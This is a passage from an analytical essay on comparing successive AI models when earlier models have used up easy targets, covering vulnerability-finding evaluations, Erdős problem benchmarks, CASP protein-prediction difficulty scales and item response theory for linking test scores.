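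The Mythos 5 system card reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that builds simulated networks for models to attack, so its tests don't need real flaws. On a simulated company network, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview both reached the end in six of ten attempts. On a simulated industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten and Mythos 5 never did. Mythos 5 was therefore no better than Mythos Preview on these tests, although it led by nearly 18 points on Firefox 147. Contamination could explain some of that lead, but so could the difference between the tasks, and the institute tested early versions of Mythos 5.

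### Giving older models the new model's finds

A cheaper test starts from a flaw that the new model found. Testers show the relevant code to older or smaller models and see whether they notice the flaw. Contamination is rarely a problem because these models usually finished training before the flaw became public.

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested other models on flaws from the Mythos Preview announcement. The best known was a 17-year-old error in FreeBSD that could give an attacker complete control of a server. Fort gave eight models the function containing the error, with some context about where its input comes from, and asked them to assess the function's security. All eight flagged the error. The smallest had 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

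The same eight models did much worse on a subtler flaw that Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD. By Fort's grading, one recovered the full explanation and another got most of it. The other six missed important parts, including one that called the code robust. The eight-out-of-eight result alone therefore gives an incomplete picture of how these models performed.

Fort had already done the search for the models. FreeBSD has an enormous amount of code, and the models saw one function that Fort knew to be faulty. Some prompts also included hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. Fort acknowledges both limitations and calls the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

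Anthropic's costs show how much the search matters. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. A test that gives a model the function containing the flaw relies on the same hindsight, because someone has already found where to look.

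A reader, Chase Brower, raised a second objection after finding that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability when given the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then tested seven models on both versions, with up to three runs each. They flagged the faulty version every time, but they also flagged the repaired version in 13 of 19 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b got both versions right every time, and with just three runs on the repaired code, its false-alarm rate could still be above 50%.

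A model that flags nearly all code will also flag the real flaws. If one function in 1,000 is faulty and a model wrongly flags 68% of the rest, as these models did with the repaired code, it will report about 680 sound functions for each faulty one. The rate on ordinary code may be much lower, because a repaired function looks almost the same as the faulty version and the prompts asked about vulnerabilities. But without results on ordinary code, eight correct flags are weak evidence that these models could have found the flaw.

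Fort replies that a well-designed harness supplies the missing parts by picking out suspicious code, giving each piece to a model with the necessary context, and filtering out false alarms. Anthropic's harness also does some of this. It ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs and gives each agent one file to focus on.

This answer is reasonable in principle, and AISLE's record supports it. When Fort wrote, AISLE's system had led to more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects without Mythos Preview. But the answer depends on the harness picking out this function, which Fort didn't test. In the Pillow experiment, the rules for choosing where to look left out 16 of the 21 known flaws. Giving a model one file with no hint is also very different from giving it one function with context. And in Anthropic's harness, Claude ranks the files and checks the reports, so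 a weaker model might do those jobs worse too.

AISLE benefits if people believe that the system matters more than the model, and Anthropic benefits if they believe the opposite. A replay that includes the search would easily settle the dispute.

A fair replay would give the older model the whole project as it was before the fix, with no hint about where to look or what kind of flaw to expect. The older model would have the same harness, tools and total budget as the new one, counting the new model's runs that found nothing. It would have to produce a working test case or satisfy judges who don't know which model wrote the report. The test should include repaired versions of the projects, to measure false alarms, and a random sample of the flaws the new model found, since those in an announcement are chosen for being impressive.

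In the worked example, a replay like this would show A making 120 of B's 268 finds after one more run. If testers instead pointed A at each faulty function, it might identify nearly all 268, and B's marginal capability would appear close to zero. The results for FreeBSD and OpenBSD could fall anywhere between these two, because nobody has published a replay that starts from the whole code.

### Epoch AI's verdict on finding and exploiting

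In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It concluded that the model is a major advance in exploiting software flaws, but left open how much better it is at finding them.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Two of the benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were hard enough to show a difference between the two models. Some people had thought the models were equally good, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks.

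Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark that still had room to measure progress in finding flaws in source code, so it looked at how many high and critical vulnerabilities 21 organisations published. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to the organisations using the model, so much of the increase could come from a sudden rise in spending. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

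Part of that argument is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI cites Fort's experiment, which tested whether models could recognize vulnerabilities, not whether they could search for them. Epoch AI also takes Mythos Preview's single find in curl as a sign that earlier tools had already found everything else the model could have found there, but the scan can't show that.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is better evidence, and Epoch AI calls the June version perhaps the closest thing to a benchmark for finding flaws. In the April version, Mythos Preview crashed a little over twice as many entry points as Opus 4.6 with the same number of runs. But Fort says Mythos Preview costs several times as much to use. On the same budget, Opus 4.6 could have had several runs at each entry point. Anthropic hasn't published how many more crashes those runs would have found, so the test doesn't show whether Mythos Preview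 finds more for the same money.

Results since the review fit its distinction between the two skills. In July Anthropic described Opus 5, a general-purpose model with no specific training for cybersecurity, as better than Opus 4.8 at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. On the OSS-Fuzz set, Opus 5 crashed about the same number of entry points as Mythos 5 but gained full control of less than a third as many targets. If the 80% isn't just the test's ceiling, a count of vulnerabilities found would show no difference between these two models, even though Mythos 5 is much better at turning a flaw into an attack.

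## Open mathematical problems as a test of successive models

Mathematicians can list open problems before anyone solves them, which is impossible with a program's undiscovered flaws. Testers can therefore give several models the same list and count the failures as well as the successes. As with software flaws, each problem solved leaves fewer for later models, which may also train on the published solutions.

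### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters and offered cash prizes for solving some. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the questions on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes Bloom's hope that modern methods would clear up the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

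Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes the problems as ranging from minor curiosities to central open problems in number theory. Mathematicians have worked on some of them for decades and had forgotten others until the website drew attention to them. The label "open" is loose. According to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten "open" problems.

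The pool of problems also gains new targets, as software does. When Feng and colleagues wrote their paper in January 2026, the list had 1,179 problems, of which 483 were solved. Quanta Magazine later counted 565 solved and 652 open. The number solved had risen by 82, but the number open had fallen by only 44 because the list had grown by 38. Some of the people who used to solve these problems have stopped. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen, told Quanta Magazine that there was no longer any point in working on them once AI had started to solve them.

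### Success rates of 1% to 2%

The mathematician Terence Tao, who started a public record of AI's contributions to the Erdős problems, has warned against judging models by their announced successes, because positive results go viral while people rarely publish negative ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported his warning and described Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's database of AI attempts. The database showed success rates of 1% to 2%, with most of the successes on easier problems.

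Even those rates may be too high. Seven's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, labels a problem "solved" if a model has produced a purported solution, whether or not a mathematician has checked it.

Counts of solved problems also mix different amounts of human help. In early 2026 Tao described a trade-off between how much of the work AI had done and how difficult or novel the solution was. The fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique. The hardest papers were mainly the work of people, who used AI for secondary tasks such as finding references. A list that gives one point for each would say little about the models. (The trade-off didn't last long. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem from 1946 about points in the plane.)

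Human help can be as small as a change of wording. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who solved several Erdős problems with GPT-5.2, found that the model made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, and did better when they made the problem sound easier than it was. Testing a new model on the same problems with better prompts would therefore measure the prompts as well as the model.

### Two sweeps of the list

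Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, published an unusually full record of their failures. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Aletheia's own checking step rejected most of its answers and kept 212 as potentially correct.

Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these. They judged 137 to be fundamentally flawed and 63 to be technically correct, but 50 of the 63 were mathematically meaningless because they answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended. That left 13 answers that were both correct and meaningful, covering 1.9% of the 700 problems. There may have been a few more among the answers that Aletheia rejected, since nobody graded those.

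Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia found five of those solutions and worked out the other three itself, although it may have absorbed the ideas indirectly during training. Its solutions to the remaining five problems seemed to be new. The count of new solutions fell from nine to five as experts found earlier work, and Quanta Magazine later put it at four. None of the five would have merited a research paper on its own. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

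Within about two months, and before the paper came out, other people independently obtained five of the 13 results (38%). By comparison, RAND found that outsiders independently discovered 5.7% of the software flaws in a stockpile it studied per year. Different searchers were evidently picking the same easy problems, so many of these would already have been solved by the time a new model arrived a few months later.

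In May 2026 a second DeepMind team used an agent to search for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The team announced that the agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine results were formal statements belonging to only seven problems, because the 353 included variants and parts of longer questions. Of these seven problems, the agent had unambiguously resolved four. A fifth counts as solved under some interpretations of its wording, and two are still open.

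So the same work can be reported as nine, five or four successes. The 353 statements were also just the ones that volunteers had already translated into Lean, so they differ in both difficulty and importance from the 700 problems in the earlier sweep.

### Announcements without a denominator

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points out that most evidence of AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled conditions. Companies often don't report how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

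For example, OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science, three of them posed by Erdős, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The model's success rate would be 50% if OpenAI had tried 20 problems and 1% if it had tried 1,000.

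OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released hundreds of papers by another internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* equates the average result to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, or 9%. The share falls to 6% if only full solutions count.

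This rate still cannot be compared with the 1.9% from December, because the problems, the effort and the standard for success all differed. To compare the models, OpenAI would have to run an older one on the same 4,000 problems.

### How FrontierMath Erdős works

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős to supply that kind of comparison. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open, selecting those that seemed most difficult and interesting. Each had to be hard enough that a solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

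This excludes the obscure problems that made up most of AI's early successes. It also reduces the risk that an old paper already contains a forgotten solution, because mathematicians have studied most of the 68 problems closely.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It works alone, though it can delegate work to copies of itself. It can keep notes and use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers that ends in 2022, but it has no internet access. To succeed, it must write a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. A separate program, Comparator, then checks that the proof is valid and proves exactly the required statement.

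The Lean requirement removes the need for referees, but it also makes the task harder. A model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean, particularly if the argument uses a known theorem that nobody has yet translated. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance conjecture as an example. The ordinary proof took 18 pages, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Part of any difference between two models' results on this test may therefore come from how well they write Lean.

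Some of the 68 conjectures also overlap, so there are slightly fewer than 68 separate targets. Three concern the number of colours needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each conjecture names one of those numbers, so a proof of one would settle all three. Another seven involve *Sidon sets*, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom think it unlikely that one idea would solve all seven, but they don't rule it out.

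### Astra's two solutions

Epoch AI tested five models on 68 conjectures: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Astra solved two of the conjectures and the other models solved none.

Astra's 2.9% is barely higher than the 1.9% from the December sweep or the 2.5% from the formal search in May, but these rates understate the progress over nine months because the problems became much harder. None of the five new solutions from the December sweep was worth its own paper, while Bloom had chosen Astra's two problems because a solution to either would be.

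But the difference between two and zero is small. If all five models were equally good and solved two problems between them, both solutions would come from the same model about one time in five. A model that scores zero may also have some ability. A model with an average chance of 4.3% on each conjecture, which is higher than Astra's score, would still fail all 68 about one time in twenty.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets or a different setup. Across all attempts Astra solved five conjectures:

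| Problem | Subject | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of the sums of pairs of numbers | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | How many connections force a network to contain every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
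| 571 | How many connections a network can have before it must contain a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These repeats are much better evidence of Astra's ability than the original score. If its chance of solving problem 74 on each attempt were below 61%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row. The corresponding figure for its four solutions to problem 126 is 47%. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that the six solutions to problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also used three.

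One success in three attempts is far less informative, since it is compatible with a chance of success anywhere from about 1% to 91%. There is also a selection effect, since problems 548 and 571 are in the table only because Astra solved them once. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving some other conjecture, it would fail all three attempts about 30% of the time, and that conjecture would then look the same as one it could never solve.

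Cost, and not just luck, helps explain why three of the five solved problems are missing from the official score. All ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, while all four solutions to the other three cost more. Astra solved one of those three, problem 1, during the benchmark run. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. At Astra's true prices, each failed attempt used $545 to $572, and the solution to problem 1 cost $405. Epoch AI corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300, which excluded problem 1.

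So at $300 an attempt, Astra would probably solve two of the five problems again. With the larger budgets and one attempt at each problem, it would solve about 3.2 on average, if the rates in the table are right (1 + 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ⅓).

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the additional $200,000 produced three more solutions at about $67,000 each. Some of that money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again, but most of the attempts were on conjectures that Astra never solved. Epoch AI tried 56 of those two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed.

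### The missing repeats by older models

The repeats establish that Astra can reliably solve two of the problems. Measuring its marginal capability also requires repeats by an older model.

The four older models made eight attempts at problems 74 and 126, and all eight failed. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all eight would fail only once in 256 times, so it is very unlikely that all four models were that good. But GPT-5.6 Sol made only two of those attempts, and with a 50% chance on each, it would fail both a quarter of the time.

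Five more attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol at each problem would cost at most $3,000. If all ten failed, we could be fairly confident that Astra is better on these two problems. If a few succeeded, Astra would still look more reliable, but GPT-5.6 Sol would have been capable of finding the proofs too. The test would have to use the version of GPT-5.6 Sol from before the solutions came out, which is easy as long as OpenAI keeps it available.

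Equal budgets also don't buy equal amounts of thinking. At the true prices, $300 buys about twice as much output from GPT-5.6 Sol as from Astra. Astra's win is more impressive because it had less output to work with.

### Problems that AI had already solved

Bloom could choose only from problems that were open in August, which excluded any that AI had solved before then. Bloom estimated that AI had already solved about three to five problems of this calibre, including the unit distance conjecture.

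If Bloom had drawn up the list at the start of 2026 by the same standard, it would also have included those three to five problems, and the systems that solved them would have at least that many successes. The August list omits those systems' best work, which makes earlier AI look weaker and the next model's first success look more like a breakthrough than it was.

The effect on the published table is probably small. OpenAI's unit distance result came from an internal model that was not among the five Epoch AI tested. Astra also loses credit, because an internal version of it had solved three Erdős problems by 1 August. And every model might have failed on the unit distance conjecture in this format, since few could write 1.2 million lines of Lean for $300.

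Choosing the hardest remaining problems has another drawback. Four models scored zero, so the test can't rank them, even if one is far better than another. An easier set could rank them. *OEIS Open*, another Epoch AI benchmark, has 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Adamczewski and Bloom call the conjectures' mathematical significance uncertain, but many moderately hard problems are more useful than a few famous ones for comparing two mid-range models.

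Bloom's judgement of difficulty is also a human one, and problems that people find hard can have simple proofs. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had been open since 1962, but Astra's proof was "surprisingly short and elegant". The solution to Problem 126 also used elementary methods. Some of the 63 conjectures that Astra didn't solve may have equally simple proofs, so a later model could solve several of them without being much better at mathematics.

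### Dropping solved problems

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. Future models may be trained on these solutions. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out every problem solved before a new model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

The remedy hasn't been needed so far. Among the models Epoch AI had tested by 29 October, the latest published cutoff was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. But when the remedy is needed, it will remove the successes of the models that came first.

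Suppose a new model has trained on Astra's five solutions, so those five problems are excluded from the comparison. Astra's recorded score on the remaining 63 must be zero, because the exclusion removed every problem it had solved. If the new model solves two of the 63, the published comparison will be two to zero.

The filtered score is the same whether the new model would have solved both or neither of problems 74 and 126 without seeing their solutions. If it would have solved both, it would have beaten the earlier model by four to two on the full set of 68. If it would have solved neither, the two models would have tied at two each.

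Astra scores zero on the remaining problems because the ones it solved were removed, just as an old model scores zero on a residual set of software flaws. The first step is again to rerun the old model, though here that would probably change little. Astra solved two of the problems exactly once in about three rounds of attempts, so the Good-Turing estimate for another round is ⅔ of a new solution, and even that assumes the larger budgets. A score of two by the new model would therefore be some evidence that it can solve problems Astra usually can't, but not that it is better overall, because the set would still exclude the problems Astra is best at.

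Removing all 17 solved problems leaves 51 and biases the comparison in both directions. Astra solved five of the 17, so removing those hurts Astra. It failed on the other 12 in its benchmark run, so removing them takes away none of its successes. But because someone has solved these 12, they are probably easier than the remaining 51. The new model might have solved many of them without help, so removing them hurts the new model.

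OpenAI's October model would also get no credit for its earlier successes on the list if it were later released and tested alongside a newer model on only the 51 remaining problems.

Epoch AI could publish a score on the full set for models trained before any solutions appeared, and a score on the filtered set for all models. The two scores aren't directly comparable, though statistical linking can help if several models have been tested on both sets. An embargo on solutions would keep the problems usable as tests for longer, but it would withhold proofs from mathematicians who want to read them.

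### When a later model fails

Epoch AI points out that contaminated problems still have one use. If a later model fails on a problem that an earlier model solved, the failure suggests that the later model is weaker. This evidence is even stronger than it would have been before the problem was contaminated, because having seen the solution can only help.

How much a later model's failure on a problem counts depends on how often Astra solved that problem. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, so a later model that fails on it several times with the same budget is very probably worse at that sort of problem. But Astra failed on problem 548 in two of three attempts, so we would expect a single failure there from a later model even if the two were equally good.

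Successes are harder to interpret, because a later model that proves the Erdős–Sós conjecture may have worked out the proof itself or remembered Astra's. It is therefore best to keep the solved problems as a separate test, where failures count against a model but successes earn it no credit.

### Unpublished solutions

First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, avoids depletion differently. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have already solved, but whose short proofs they have never published or posted online. The problems are a true holdout, and the organisers know that each one has a solution.

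The first round took place in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems, at least a couple of which had been open for years before their contributors solved them. For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, using models that were publicly available on 28 May. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees per submission, without knowing which system had written them.

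Seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one of the four systems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. To pass, a proof had to be essentially flawless or need only minor revisions. Because the seven successes combine the results of all four systems, the best single system could have passed anywhere from two to seven.

These May systems did far better on First Proof than newer models did on FrontierMath Erdős in August, but the difference reflects the problems and the rules, not which models are better. First Proof's problems have short proofs that a specialist has already found, and the models could write their proofs in ordinary mathematical English. An Erdős conjecture may need ideas that nobody has had, and may even be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

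First Proof is small and hard to repeat. With ten problems, one lucky proof changes the score by ten percentage points. The referees also consider novelty, exposition and citations, so two panels might grade the same proof differently, and every new system needs another round of refereeing. Once the contributors publish their solutions, the batch is no longer a holdout. A higher score on the next batch could then come from better models or easier problems.

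Some open problems have answers that a computer can check directly, such as a graph with a certain property, so grading them requires neither Lean nor referees. Another Epoch AI benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, has 50 problems of this kind. But most mathematical questions call for a proof and can't be put in this form. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect model would fail on them. In July 2026 it removed two problems because their checking programs couldn't reliably recognise a correct answer.

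First Proof has a clear advantage over a list of open problems for comparing successive models, because its organisers can choose new problems without regard to what earlier AI systems have solved. An old model can then start each batch on the same terms as a new one. The organisers would need to rerun the old systems on each batch. The computing would cost little, but rerunning the four systems from May would give the referees about 40 more proofs to read.

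## Adjusting scores for the difficulty of the remaining targets

Testers can't always give an old and a new model the same targets. The developer may have withdrawn the old model, or the new one may have trained on the solutions to the early targets. Testers can still compare the scores if they know how hard each set of targets was.

In the pool of 1,000 targets from the probability model, model A found 54% in its first sweep and left 459. A second run would find 145 of those. Assuming that the remaining targets are no harder than the rest gives an estimate of 248, which is 54% of 459. Testers who know which targets are easy, medium and hard can get the correct figure by applying A's first-sweep rates for those groups, 80%, 20% and 1%, to the remaining targets. If they can only separate the easy targets from the others, their estimate is 148, which is almost as accurate.

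Adjusting scores is hard mainly because testers have to measure difficulty without relying on the results they are correcting. They can estimate it from features of the targets, infer it from many models' results on overlapping tests, or treat any target that past models failed as hard.

### How CASP compares one round with the next

Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has asked researchers to predict the folded shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Experimenters work out the real shapes but keep them private until the predictions are in, so the targets are a holdout. Each round has new targets, so a higher average score could mean better methods or easier proteins. *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category* says that without an objective measure of difficulty, nobody can tell how comparable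 two rounds are.

The main part of the contest has such a measure. Predictors traditionally started from a *template*, a known structure that resembles the target, and the assessors measure how good the best available template is. Kryshtafovych, Venclovas and colleagues (2005), in *Progress Over the First Decade of CASP Experiments*, compared each target with every structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and picked the most similar one. They recorded how much of the target lines up with that template, and what share of the aligned amino acids are identical. They then ranked the targets on both figures and took the average:

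difficulty = (rank by structure + rank by sequence) ÷ 2

They also tried 15 other formulas and kept this one because it best predicted the accuracy of the best models, so the scale partly depends on the methods it is used to judge. It describes what predictors found hard between 1994 and 2004.

CASP's main accuracy score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A score of about 20 is little better than random. Plotting each round's scores against target difficulty gives a curve, and a higher curve means better predictions for targets of similar difficulty. For targets of medium difficulty, the best scores doubled from about 30 in 1994 to 60 in 2004. For the easiest targets, the best scores hardly changed because they were already above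 90.

The curves are especially useful when the mix of targets changes. Among targets with usable templates, those of 2018 were somewhat easier on average than those of 2016, so a higher average score would have been weak evidence of better predictions. Croll, Sammito and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13*, found that the best predictions had also improved on targets of the same difficulty, continuing a recovery from a stall around 2014.

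### What AlphaFold did to the scale

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 greatly weakened the link between templates and accuracy. *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* tested whether predictions could help experimenters solve structures from X-ray data, and found useful ones at every level of difficulty. The highest-scoring prediction was for a target whose best template shared only 9.8% of its sequence. The scale rates such a target as hard, even though AlphaFold2 predicted it well.

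The old scale could still help show how much AlphaFold2 had improved on earlier methods, because estimating how the 2018 methods would have done on the 2020 targets only requires a scale that predicts those methods' accuracy. Estimating how AlphaFold2 would do on other proteins requires a scale that predicts AlphaFold2's accuracy. Similarly, a difficulty measure that predicts an old vulnerability finder's results is enough to estimate its score on a residual set, but estimating the new model's full-pool capability requires a measure that predicts the new model's results.

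Single proteins soon stopped being a useful test of progress. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best scores barely changed between 2022 and 2024, probably because most predictions already matched the experiments as closely as experimental error allows. Of the 21 targets that remained hard, with a best score below 90, all but three came from proteins with at least 500 amino acids. Accuracy seemed to rise for complexes of several proteins, but some of the gain may have come from easier targets.

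The 2024 assessment also included the public AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 servers, which amounts to rerunning an old model on new targets. On single proteins, both had the same median score, but AlphaFold2 scored more than 10 points lower on seven targets. Their scores can be compared without adjusting for difficulty because both servers predicted the same proteins.

### A database that keeps growing

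CASP's difficulty scale depends on the date, because assessors compare each target with the structures available when predictors were working on it. A protein with no known relative in 1994 might have had a close one by 2004, and would then have counted as easier. This is fair, since predictors in 2004 could have used the relative's structure as a template.

But the scale is based only on the best template. Predictors also benefit from additional templates and from the sequences of related proteins, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues left out of their 2005 formula. By 2019, according to Croll and colleagues, genome databases were doubling about every seven months. Some of the improvement at a given difficulty could therefore come from more data rather than better methods.

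A similar scale for software could grade each flaw by how closely it resembles the nearest published one. Researchers already feed curl's new CVEs to AI models to find similar mistakes, so resemblance probably makes a flaw easier to find. Testers would have to compare each flaw only with those published before the model's training cutoff, plus any the harness lets the model look up. The same flaw could then be graded hard for an old model and easy for a new one.

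The mix of targets changed again in 2026, when CASP focused its 17th round on areas where deep learning still does badly, such as antibodies bound to their antigens, RNA and very large proteins (CASP, 2026). The average score could therefore fall even if every method had improved. CASP plans to apply earlier scoring criteria where possible, but that doesn't make the targets comparable.

Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of an international protein structure prediction competition. Rankings like these compare methods on the same targets, so they don't show how much any method has improved since 2024.

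### When people and AI find different things hard

Most software flaws and open problems have no equivalent of a template, so testers may turn to expert ratings. These are reliable only if the experts haven't seen the solution, because a flaw often looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. Even then, they describe what people find hard, and Bloom's selection of difficult Erdős conjectures included one with a short, elegant proof. Severity ratings are not a substitute because they don't measure how hard a flaw is to find.

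The time people take to solve a task is more objective, but it can be measured only for tasks that somebody has finished. An abandoned attempt gives only a minimum. The number of years a problem has stayed open is a poor substitute, since some problems stayed open only because few people knew about them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability score based on many benchmarks and compared it with the model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take on the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Models with higher scores can therefore generally do longer tasks, but this doesn't mean that a task that takes a person a day is always harder for AI than one that takes an hour. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index*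 points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, and therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

Depletion makes this mismatch worse. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that would each take an expert an hour to find. Model A has a 0.8 chance of finding each of 50 easier flaws and a 0.2 chance of finding each of 50 harder ones, so its first sweep finds 50. That leaves 10 of the easier flaws and 40 of the harder ones, and a second run would find 16. An adjustment based on human time would predict 25, because each remaining flaw would still take an expert an hour. Each AI sweep removes the targets that are easy for AI, including some that are hard for people, so the remaining targets are harder for AI than an estimate based on human time would suggest.

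### Linking two tests through shared items

Educational testers have long had to compare students who sat different exams. Their solution, *item response theory*, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together, using this formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Each model has an ability, and each item, such as a question or a vulnerability, has a difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The slope, *a*, determines how quickly that chance changes as ability moves away from the difficulty. With *a* at 1, a model has a 73% chance on an item one unit below its ability and an 88% chance on one two units below.

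Suppose an old model has taken an early test, a new model has taken a later one, and both have taken a shared set of items. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all items within a set are equally hard and *a* is 1.

| | Early set | Shared set | Late set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | 50% | Predicted: 27% |
| New model | Predicted: 88% | 73% | 50% |

On the shared set, the new model scores 73% and the old model 50%, which puts the new model's ability one unit higher. If the shared set has a difficulty of 0, the old model's ability is 0 and the new model's is 1. The old model's 73% on the early set then implies a difficulty of −1 for that set, and the new model's 50% on the late set implies a difficulty of 1. We can then use the formula to calculate the two missing scores. The new model is ahead on every set, even though it scored lower on its own test than the old model did on its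 own.

A third model can also link the two sets. Suppose the old and new models have no items in common, but another model scores 82% on the early set and 38% on the late one. Under the formula, the late set is two units harder. The old model's ability is one unit above the early set's difficulty, and the new model's ability equals the late set's difficulty, so the new model again leads by one unit.

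In the pool of 1,000 targets, A's own results can link the residual set to the original pool. A finds 54% of the original pool and 32% of the residual set when it runs again, and the formula uses these two rates to estimate how much harder the residual set is. With that correction, B's 58% on the residual set becomes a predicted 78% on the original pool, close to the true 76%. The small error arises because the formula treats all targets within each set as equally hard.

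The link fails if testers use A's recorded score of zero instead of its score from a fresh run. No finite ability produces a score of exactly zero, so the formula gives no answer. If testers replace the zero with 0.1%, the formula works but predicts that B would have found 99.9% of the original pool.

Linking also assumes that the shared items are equally hard for both models, and contamination breaks this assumption. If the new model in the table had seen some of the solutions and scored 88% on the shared set instead of 73%, its estimated lead would double from one unit to two.

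### From single items to whole benchmarks

Ho and colleagues applied the same formula to whole benchmarks, treating each one as a single item with a percentage score. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. The researchers left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because it would provide too few links.

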